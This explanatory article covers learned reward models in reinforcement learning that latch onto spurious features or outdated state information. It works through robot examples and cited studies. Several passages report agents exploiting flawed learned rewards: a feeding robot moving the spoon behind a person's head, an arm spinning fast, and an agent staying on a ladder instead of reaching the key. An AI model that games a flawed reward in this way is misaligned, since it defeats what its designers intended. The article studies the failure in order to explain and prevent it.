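# Learned reward functions that rely on spurious features or outdated state information

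## What is a learned reward function, and how can it respond to the wrong thing?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. For a board game, a programmer can write the reward in one line, such as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Nobody has such a formula for a robot that tidies a kitchen, so engineers collect data about good and bad behaviour and fit a function to it, usually a neural network, to score what the robot does. That function is a learned reward function, or reward model. It should match the true reward, which expresses what the designer or user wants. Researchers know the true reward in most experiments because they built the task around it. Outside the laboratory they usually don't, which is why they need a reward model.

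A reward model can score its training data correctly and still respond to the wrong thing, such as a dashboard light or the place where a cup used to be.

### A robot, a cup and a tray

Suppose a robot arm has to pick a cup up off a table and set it on a tray. The state, s, describes the situation at one moment, including the angles of the joints, whether the gripper is open, and where the cup and tray are. An action, a, is a command to the motors. The action leads to a new state, s′, and s, a and s′ together make up a transition. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) uses the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a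 discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The discount factor says how much a later reward counts. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the robot gets a reward of 1 at the step when the cup lands on the tray and 0 at every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a cup that lands at step 10 yields a return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A cup that lands at step 20 yields about 0.12, so the quicker policy has the higher return.

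In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines a Markov state as one that includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The current state may therefore contain old information, such as memories of earlier sensor readings, and even the fact that the agent is unsure where an object is.

### Fitting a reward to data

The same chapter advises designers to reward the result they want rather than a way of getting it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. This advice is hard to follow for some physical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces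 behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. The problem is easier in a simulator, where a program can read the exact coordinates of a cup. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) points out that real-world experiments offer no such access, which makes a model that works from camera images attractive.

The most direct way to get such a model is regression, in which an engineer takes transitions with known rewards and adjusts the network until its outputs match those labels. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using transitions produced by an expert policy and labels from the game or simulator itself. They expected cleaner results than noisy and biased human data would give, and careless labelling cannot explain any errors in their models. A looser variant labels only the total reward for a whole trajectory, so the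 network must learn rewards for individual steps that add up to that total.

People find it hard to put consistent numbers on behaviour, however, and easier to say which of two clips is better. Preference learning fits a reward to such judgements. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

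P(A preferred to B) = exp(R̂(A)) / [exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))].

Suppose the model's rewards add up to 2.0 in clip A, where the cup reaches the tray, and 0.5 in clip B, where it tips over. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39/9.04, or 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B, and in the second case training shifts the network's weights to narrow or reverse the gap between the two totals. Christiano and his co-workers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 82% to about 79%. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and with 700 human comparisons per task their agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in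 a set of simulated robotics tasks.

The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the level of a learned reward has no meaning of its own. The label records which clip the person preferred, but not why. If the tray always stood at the right-hand end of the table, "the cup is on the tray" and "the gripper is at the right-hand end" may explain every comparison equally well.

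A third source of data is demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. This requires somebody who can demonstrate the task, which rules out, for example, a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human one. Another method takes less work and uses the order of frames in a video. Many systems assume that later frames of a successful demonstration are closer to completion than earlier ones, and train on that order, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Krack and his co-authors object that this ties the reward to one solution and leaves it undefined in states that no demonstration visited.

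By 2026 much of the work on robot rewards had moved to vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text together. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define such a reward model as a function R(o₁…o_T; c) that takes a sequence of camera observations and a written instruction c and returns a score for every step. Some developers prompt a general model to analyse the video frame by frame and give scores. Others fine-tune a vision-language model on progress labels, or train a reward model on successful runs and artificial failures made by shuffling or otherwise altering those runs. Developers can use the scores to train a policy or to pick the best of several candidate actions while the robot is running.

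### What the function receives

A learned reward function's output depends only on its input and its trained weights. Inputs vary considerably in how much of the past they include.

| Input | Past information in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current state or image, R(s) | None, unless the state includes a memory | Krack and colleagues: two camera views of the present moment and a written goal |
| One transition, R(s,a,s′) or R(s,s′) | The state before the action | Michaud and colleagues, in small grid worlds |
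| Stack of recent frames | A fraction of a second | Christiano and colleagues: the last four frames of an Atari game |
| Video up to the present | Potentially everything since the start | Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*: sampled frames, always including the first |
| Video of the whole episode | Everything from start to finish | Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*: one score from 1 to 5 |

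The notation can hide what a reward depends on. For Atari games, Michaud's group wrote the reward as R(s′), a function of the new state alone, but s′ was a stack of the four latest frames, so it included three older ones. Ding treats R(s,a,s′) and R(s,a) as interchangeable. In a fixed environment they are, because averaging R(s,a,s′) over the possible next states gives R(s,a). But that average depends on how the environment behaves. If someone swaps the tray for a slippery one, the averaged reward for releasing the cup there is out of date, while a reward computed from s′ can still reflect where the cup ended up.

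A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on the history of states and not only on the current transition. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes several tasks with such rewards, in which the state contains only the agent's position on a plane. In one, a treasure zone gives no reward unless the agent has first collected a key from another zone. In another, the treasure zone gives a reward of -1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that. In both tasks, position alone does not determine the reward. The usual remedy is to give the reward model a hidden state, a summary of the past that it updates at each step and reads along with the current input. *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives another example of a non-Markovian task, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do double backflips from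 300 human comparisons. The reward had to depend on the number of rotations completed, and an agent trained with a Markovian reward failed to learn the trick.

A designer has a good reason to give the reward model a long video, but long videos also contain a lot of information about earlier states that is now outdated.

### Spurious features

A spurious feature is an input that correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not determine it. The best-known example comes from imitation learning rather than reward learning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver's actions. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked.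 Both networks fit the recorded drives well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking rather than its cause.

The car is a thought experiment, but their experiments had the same result. They printed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen of the Atari game Pong. A network given this number predicted held-out expert moves better than one without it, but earned less reward when it played. They also cite earlier driving results by Wang and co-workers, in which a network given the car's past positions made better predictions on recorded data than one without them. But it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

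Michaud's group applied the example to rewards. A reward model is trained on recordings in which the light is on every time the human brakes, and it learns to give positive reward for braking with the light on. Whereas the copying network fails to brake for a pedestrian, the faulty reward model rewards braking itself. Since pressing the pedal always turns on the light, an agent could collect reward by braking on an empty road.

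Christiano's group dealt with a similar feature in 2017. Atari games display the score, so a reward model could in theory infer the reward from the display without learning anything about the game. The group painted the score area black in all seven games they used, and also blanked out the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) formalise the general case in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The true reward r(x) depends on causal features x, but the model fits a function of both x and nuisance features z. These may be correlated with x because the two share a cause or because of how people collected the data. If z tracks x closely enough in the training set, it will also track x in a test set from the same source, so a low test error won't reveal that the model relies on z. They call it reward misidentification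 when a learned reward has low test error but produces poor behaviour once an agent optimises it.

The correlation breaks under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a model was fitted on and those in which it is used. The world may change, as when somebody covers the dashboard, but the agent can also cause the shift itself. A reward model that has seen mostly expert trajectories must score a new agent's clumsy early attempts, and later whatever odd behaviour happens to earn high scores.

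Tian, Wu and Bajcsy found the same problem in three current robot reward models. They tested the models on a video in which a robot was supposed to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models kept giving high scores. The researchers attribute this to the models putting too much weight on signs of progress that merely correlate with success in their training data, which contain few failures. Across a larger set of robot videos, the models agreed with human rankings 72 to 77% of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50%.

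### Stale state information

Stale state information describes an earlier state of the world that no longer holds. Suppose the robot's cup starts 0.2 metres from the left edge of the table, and a person slides it to 0.6 metres after the episode begins. If the reward is minus the gripper's distance from the cup's position in the first frame, a gripper at the empty spot gets 0, the best possible score, while a gripper beside the actual cup gets −0.4. If nobody moved the cup in any of the training videos, its first and current positions were always the same, so the data contained no evidence about which one the network should use.

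A reward function with no errors can still give the wrong reward if its input is stale. For example, a tracking program may lose sight of the cup and keep reporting that it is 0.2 metres from the gripper. A reward model that correctly responds to the distance between gripper and cup will then score the outdated distance. A spurious feature, however, can be up to date. The brake light is spurious, but it accurately shows that the car is braking now.

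Spurious features and outdated state information overlap when an old position predicted reward only because the object stood there during training. Suppose the cup stood at 0.2 metres in every training episode, and the network learned that a gripper at 0.2 metres is good. The old position is then a spurious feature, and the network needs no memory to respond to it because the location is stored in its weights. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports a similar result in a robot experiment, where models that learned only from corrections of the arm's movement assigned high cost to the area around the initial positions of a laptop and a cup. Deleting the first frame from the input would help a model that reads the cup's position from that frame, but not one that has stored the position in its weights.

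## How does a reward model come to value where an object used to be?

A reward model may use a place on the table as a substitute for the object that stood there. It may reward a place because people expected going there to lead to something good. Or it may get the old location from earlier video frames, which it needs for other purposes. Each of these errors requires different training data to correct.

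### A place as a substitute for an object

Suppose a robot arm moves along a table and should keep its gripper away from a laptop. In every training recording the laptop stands 0.30 metres from the left edge. An engineer fits a cost, which is a negative reward, of the form

cost = w₁ · (near the laptop) + w₂ · (near 0.30 m).

Each bracket equals 1 if the gripper is within 0.10 metres and 0 otherwise. The true cost is 1 near the laptop and 0 elsewhere, so the right weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

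In these recordings, however, the two brackets always have the same value, so the data only require that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and even (3, −2) all fit perfectly, and more recordings of the same table would not distinguish between them.

The final weights depend on the training procedure. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², its slope with respect to either weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1, so both weights move by the same amount at each step. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, both go to 0.10, then 0.18, then 0.244, and approach 0.5.

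The even split depends on the starting weights and the units. Starting from (0, 0.6), the same procedure ends at (0.2, 0.8), because equal steps preserve the gap between the weights. If the position bracket equalled 2 instead of 1 near the old spot, training from zero would attribute 0.8 of the penalty to position and 0.2 to the laptop. A neural network has far more weights and its split is harder to predict, but the ambiguity in the data is the same.

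Now somebody moves the laptop to 0.70 metres.

| Gripper's location | True cost | Learned cost, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m, over the laptop | 1 | 0.5·1 + 0.5·0 = 0.5 |
| 0.30 m, over the empty spot | 0 | 0.5·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 |

The model now assigns the same penalty to the laptop and the empty spot. If a detour around either adds a penalty of 0.6, a planner using the learned penalties will carry a full cup straight over the laptop, although the true penalty of 1 would justify the detour. If the detour adds only 0.4, the planner will avoid the laptop but will also take a needless detour around the empty spot.

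One edited scene fixes this, with the laptop left at 0.70, the gripper at 0.30 and the cost labeled zero. It gives the equation w₁·0 + w₂·1 = 0, so w₂ = 0. The old recordings still give w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 1. Moving the gripper could not have supplied the new equation while the laptop stayed at 0.30, because both brackets would have changed together.

### Moving the arm or moving the laptop

This is awkward for robotics, because people often correct a robot by pushing its arm. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced FERL, a method for handling pushes that the robot's existing features cannot explain. After such a push, the robot asks for feature traces, which are paths along which one feature steadily weakens. To teach a robot to avoid a laptop, a person places the gripper above the laptop and moves the arm away, several times and in different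 directions.

A neural network learns the feature φ(s), a number between 0 and 1, from the order of the states in each trace. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the feature values of two states in place of the reward totals of two clips.

Every pair of states in a trace counts as a comparison, so a trace of 39 states, the average in the reward-learning experiments, yields 741 comparisons. Further comparisons draw the starting points of all traces towards one common value and the end points towards another. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

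Bobu's group did test a learned laptop feature with the laptop in a place where it had never stood during training. They taught the feature using traces recorded with the laptop in various positions, which is the remedy from the worked example, and the result closely resembled the true feature. But they had to restrict the network's input, because spurious correlations noticeably damaged the feature when the network received all 36 numbers describing the gripper's orientation and the positions of joints and objects. A procedure that automatically chose between positions and orientation picked the right set in about 85% of experiments.

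They also asked twelve people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator. The results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's, although the researchers had told the participants which features to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. A person teaches each feature separately, and the robot then learns how to combine them.

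In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues reversed the procedure with FERRET, a system in which the robot replays a fixed motion while a person moves the objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit. Editing the scene also lets people express preferences that they can't express by pushing the arm, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. The person works with a virtual robot in extended reality and can also change an object's attributes, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

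They compared FERL with two kinds of network. The relational model looks at each object separately. For each one it receives the gripper's position relative to the object, the distances to its centre and outline, its type, and attributes such as "open" or "fragile", plus the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. A small network g turns this list, rₒ, into a score for object o, and the model combines the scores as

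φ = softplus(τ · log Σₒ exp(g(rₒ)/τ)), with τ = 0.5,

before rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the sum stays close to the highest score. With two objects scoring 2 and 0, it comes to 2.01. (Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the output positive.) Since the inputs are relative, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the right changes them in the same way as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the left.

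The graph model represents the scene as a network of points, with one for the gripper and nine for each object. It passes information along the connections between them and isn't given a ready-made list of relations. One version, Graph, scales all relative positions by a fixed number and passes information twice. The other, SoftGraph, limits the influence of large or distant objects and passes information once.

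When a laptop was the only object to avoid, all the models eventually learned the feature from corrections to the arm, though Graph needed more traces. Only the relational model learned roughly the same feature from scene edits as it had from arm corrections. With scene edits, the graph models penalized too wide an area, and FERL learned little beyond small regions directly above the laptop.

The harder test placed a cup, which the robot did not need to avoid, beside the laptop. The researchers trained each model on increasing numbers of traces, using five random seeds for each number, and tested it with the laptop in a new place. After arm corrections, every model still assigned high cost near the objects' initial positions. After scene edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned something close to the true feature. The graph models again assigned high cost to too wide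 an area, and FERL failed to connect the cost with the laptop.

The relational model failed after arm corrections even though it receives no absolute coordinates and cannot store "0.30 metres" directly. This is probably because a cup that never moves marks the same spot. A table does too, and Ngui's group warn that a graph network may use the table as a proxy for absolute position. Removing coordinates from the input is therefore not enough if the laptop never moves relative to everything else.

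In a third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL has no input for attributes, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The graph models did best, with close to zero error for the closed cup, so the relational model was not better in every respect.

The evidence is still thin. The researchers produced all the traces themselves, and a user study is still to come. The scenes were simple, and they entered object types and attributes by hand. They measured the accuracy of the learned feature, not the behaviour of a robot optimising it. FERL's poor results with these particular edits also don't prove that it can never learn about a movable object. In 2020 it handled a relocated laptop after training on traces with the laptop in several places.

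### Rewarding what people expect to happen next

For example, a robot might have to put a cup on a tray when the cups are in the left of two closed cupboards. A person compares a clip of the robot opening the left cupboard with a clip of it opening the right one. Neither clip shows a cup on a tray, so the true reward is zero in both, but the person sensibly prefers the first.

The standard preference formula from the previous section does not account for this kind of foresight. It models people's preferences as comparisons of the rewards inside the clips, so a reward model trained with it has to assign reward to the open left cupboard itself.

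Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a different account of how people choose. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward a person expects from that state onwards. On their account, people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected during the clip plus the value of its final state:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + V(final state).

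Suppose a person compares two one-step clips that start in the same state s₀ and end in s₁ and s₁′. If they judge each clip by its reward plus the value of its final state, they compare r(s₀) + V(s₁) with r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The shared term cancels, so their choice depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′). In the standard formula used to fit the reward model, the same choice depends on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′), where r̂ is the learned reward. The best fit is therefore r̂ = V plus a constant, which means the model has learned value instead of reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this for unlimited data in which such comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

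In the cupboard example, suppose the robot needs five more steps to get a cup onto the tray after opening the left door, and nine after opening the right door by mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of these two states are 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and 0.9⁹ = 0.39, so the learned reward will be 0.20 higher for the open left cupboard. If somebody then moves all the cups to the right cupboard, the two values swap. The true reward has not changed, since a cup on the tray is still worth 1, but the learned reward remains 0.20 higher for the open left cupboard.

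Marklund and Van Roy's examples involve beliefs that were wrong from the start, such as a person who thinks a robot leaving one side of a grid will reappear on the other. A belief that was right when the person compared the clips but later went out of date leads to the same error. More recordings with the cups in different cupboards might help a model that can see the cups, but here the closed doors hide them.

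Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to challenge the idea that a little extra reward for useful steps is harmless and may even speed up learning. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state with reward −1, which leads to a goal state with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

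Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 1%. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under this learned reward, the cycle earns (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there permanently and collect a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

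The trap occurs only when the agent cannot visit the rewarding state often but can easily stay in, or return to, a state that leads there. A robot that is rewarded whenever the left cupboard is open could likewise leave it open all day.

The theorem about severe failure covers only this small environment, but Marklund's group also cites a 2018 experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of continuing to the key.

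Marklund and Van Roy separate reward from value by fitting a reward function r and a value function V at the same time, then using only r to train the agent. They tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short trajectories to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

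Learning was faster when both trajectories in a pair ended in the same state, because the value terms then cancel. For the cupboards, that would mean comparing only clips that end with the same doors open and the cups in the same places. However, the simulated people chose exactly according to the formula, and the experiment used a table of 25 rewards rather than a neural network with image inputs.

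### Tasks that need a memory

A reward model needs information about the past for instructions such as "fetch the key, then open the door" when the current input does not show whether the robot has fetched the key. Showing the model only the present, which would be the simplest way to stop it from using an object's old position, therefore fails for such instructions.

Early and colleagues, whose treasure-and-key task appeared in the previous section, handle such cases with a hidden state. It is a list of numbers, h, that changes according to a rule δ:

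hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), and the reward is R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

They learned δ and R from the total rewards of whole trajectories. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) for the hidden state, and its gates control how much old information carries over to the next step. Their most accurate design overall also sent the current state and action directly to the part of the network that computes the reward, so the hidden state only had to carry information about the past.

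On the key task, this design predicted total reward with a mean squared error of 0.39, against 7.76 for a model without memory. The agent also needs the memory. Agents that received the true reward but no hidden information did badly because they could not tell whether they already had the key. A program, not people, produced all the labels.

A hidden state can also carry information that the reward does not depend on. When the researchers plotted the hidden states for the key task, "key" and "no key" formed separate groups, but the states also separated by which of two areas the agent had started from. The starting area does not affect the true reward. The plot shows that the learned reward could have used this information, but not whether it did.

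Another task has a treasure zone that moves left and right at constant speed. The reward model isn't given the zone's position and must infer it from elapsed time. If the zone stopped, the model would presumably keep rewarding the agent for standing where the zone would have been if it had kept moving.

A reward machine is a much more restricted kind of memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states U with rules for moving between them. A labelling function reports events in the environment, such as "picked up the key". Each event may move the machine to another state, and the machine's state determines which reward function applies. For the key and the door, the rules could look like this:

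| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Reaches the door | No key yet | 0 |
| No key yet | Picks up the key | Key fetched | 0 |
| Key fetched | Opens the door | Finished | 1 |

The reward is non-Markovian in the environment's state s alone, since arriving at the door can earn 0 or 1 from the same state. It is Markovian in the pair (s, u), where u is the machine's state, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods work on the pair. A machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. Machines with more states can also express sequences, loops and conditions, but not rewards that require counting without an upper limit.

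A machine with so little memory cannot carry the laptop's old location forward unless one of its states records it. But it can still be out of date. The machine above stays in "Key fetched" if somebody takes the key away from the robot. That is correct if the instruction was about the order of events. If the robot has to be holding the key when it opens the door, it is wrong, and the designer must add a rule for losing the key.

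A wrong label has a similar effect. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model reports the events from camera images. One false report of "picked up the key" would put an ordinary machine into the wrong state for the rest of the episode, so their system keeps a probability for every state.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the robot picks up the key at a given step, and the vision model reports 90% of pickups but also reports one at 10% of the other steps. After one report, the probability that the robot has the key is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, and the reward reflects that uncertainty. The vision model also evaluates images one at a time, because such models tend to give an image a higher score just because it comes later in a sequence. In tests on a grid world, robotic manipulation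 and 3D object collection, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with other rewards based on vision-language models.

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns the machine itself from experience. The algorithm chooses sequences of events for the agent to try, and builds a machine that reproduces the rewards the agent receives. In the paper's treasure hunt, the agent earns 10 for getting a map, 70 for then hiring a guide, 95 for collecting the treasure and 180 for selling it to a jeweller. If it gets the map, visits the jeweller and then goes to the treasure, it earns 10, 0 and 0.

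The method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) first assumes that the reward depends on the current transition alone, and adds memory only if the data contradict this. It looks for reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state earned different rewards at different times, and searches for the smallest machine that explains them all. The trained agents reached optimal performance on four office errands, such as bringing coffee to an office.

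A small machine can store less irrelevant history, but the search for one can be slow. Solving took about 0.1 seconds in total for the coffee errand and 12,000 seconds for a patrol of four rooms in a fixed order. The method also assumes noise-free rewards and a limited set of distinct states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the machines to noisy rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function.

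### Telling needed history from stale history

The idea of a reward conflict also gives a test for any reward model with a memory. The test compares two recordings that have different pasts but end with exactly the same current input, and checks whether the true reward differs between them and whether the learned reward does.

| | Learned reward differs | Learned reward is the same |
|---|---|---|
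| **True reward differs** | The model uses history it needs | The model lacks history it needs |
| **True reward is the same** | The model responds to stale or irrelevant history | The model correctly ignores the past |

In the key task, two recordings can both end with the robot opening the door, though only one includes an earlier visit to the key. The true reward is 1 with the visit and 0 without it, so the model needs information from earlier frames. The faulty reward from the previous section was minus the gripper's distance from the cup's position in the first frame. If two recordings end with the cup and gripper in plain view at 0.6 metres, but the cup started at 0.2 metres in one and 0.4 metres in the other, the true reward is 0 for both. The faulty model gives −0.4 and −0.2 because it still uses the cup's starting position, which no longer matters.

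To tell whether a reward model is wrong to rely on an object's old location, someone has to know the true reward for both recordings or ask a person to judge them. Examining the model alone, for instance with a saliency map, is not enough. The answer can also change within an episode. While the cupboard is closed, the place where the robot last saw the cup is the best evidence of where the cup is. That memory is out of date once the door opens and the robot can see the cup somewhere else.

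Ordinary training data may not contain the pairs that the test requires. In Hyde and Santos's coffee errand, an agent without memory did as well as the others, but only because the shortest route to the office passed the coffee. If all the recordings had followed that route, nobody could have used them to determine whether the reward was for bringing coffee or just for reaching the office.

The same goes for a model that receives both the laptop's current position and its position in the first frame. Moving the laptop between recordings teaches the model not to rely on a fixed spot on the table. But the first and current positions still agree in every recording, so the weights on those two features are as ambiguous as w₁ and w₂ were at the start. To separate them, somebody has to move the laptop during a recording.

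## Why can a reward model be accurate on test data and still be wrong?

Engineers usually check a reward model on data they held back from training. In preference learning, the usual score is test accuracy, the share of held-back comparisons in which the model gives the higher total reward to the clip the person preferred. This check catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but often misses one that relies on the wrong feature.

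### Causes and correlates

Tien and colleagues drew the problem as a causal diagram, which in simplified form looks like this:

z ↔ x → r(x) → label ← noise

The label depends on the true reward r(x) and on noise in people's choices. The nuisance features z correlate with the causal features x but don't affect the reward. The reward model is trained on x, z and the labels, without information about which features determine the reward. Only examples where x and z predict different labels can show which of them matters.

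Suppose the robot's tray usually stands at the right end of the table, so that in 97% of the comparisons the better clip also ends with the gripper further to the right. A model that responds only to the gripper's position will get 97% of the training comparisons right, and about the same share of any test comparisons from the same source. A larger test set would only estimate that accuracy more precisely. If someone moves the tray to the left end and the relationship reverses, the model will pick the better clip about 3% of the time.

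The position-only model's missing 3% should be a warning, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano's group assumed, a perfect reward model would agree with 95% of their labels and the position-only model with about 92%.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study the same problem in reward models that score language models' answers. One of their conditions for learning the right reward is that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. To test what happens when some combinations are rare, they used a dataset of chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a true reward that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾, and varied the correlation between the two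 in the training data. The reward models received only the text.

| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on new examples, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on the usual test data hardly changed, while accuracy on the shifted examples fell by almost 7 points. A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme, since the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. Every combination occurred in the training data, so unlimited data would have solved the problem, but the informative combinations were too rare in a limited amount. *ReCouPLe*, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), makes up for this shortage by also using people's reasons for their choices.

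### Three robots with good test scores

Tien's group carried out the first systematic study of agents trained on such rewards, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and recorded its trajectories while replacing some, all or none of its actions with random ones. A program then used the true reward to compare 324 of these trajectories with one another, which produced 52,326 pairs without labelling errors. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The researchers fitted a reward model, trained a new policy on it for a million steps, and compared this policy with a reference policy trained for equally long on the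 true reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return, new policy / reference | True return, new policy / reference | Success rate, new policy / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

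In Feeding, the new policy had a learned return of 277 but a true return of −27, while the reference policy had a learned return of 124 and a true return of 129. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the training algorithm failed to find a good policy, because the reference policy should then have had the higher learned return.

In HalfCheetah, another simulated task, a two-legged robot has to run. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly ranked the reference policy above the new one, scoring them 816 and 191, so the problem was in the new policy's training. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

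More data of the same kind did not reliably help. In Feeding, increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 44% and then 60%. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.962 and then 0.966, but the true return improved from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. The data is also less varied than the number of pairs suggests, since all 52,326 are combinations of the same 324 trajectories.

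### Behind the head and round in circles

The feeding robot learned to move the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Let d be the spoon's front-to-back position relative to the mouth in metres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The robot moved the spoon this way because the learned reward increased steadily with d, whereas one part of the true reward is minus the distance, −|d|.

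| Spoon's position | d | True reward for distance | Learned reward for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10 cm in front | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The learned reward and the intended reward are identical in front of the face. Most of the recordings show an approach to the mouth from the front, and the test recordings come from the same process, so few comparisons distinguish the two rewards. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will keep moving past the mouth.

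The spoon's position relative to the mouth determines the true reward, so it isn't a nuisance feature, but the model used it in the wrong way. Reward misidentification therefore covers more cases than the simple diagram with x and z shows.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Its true reward depends on the fingertip's distance from the target, with a penalty for strong motor commands, and not on joint speed. But high speeds were slightly correlated with high rewards in the training data, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight.

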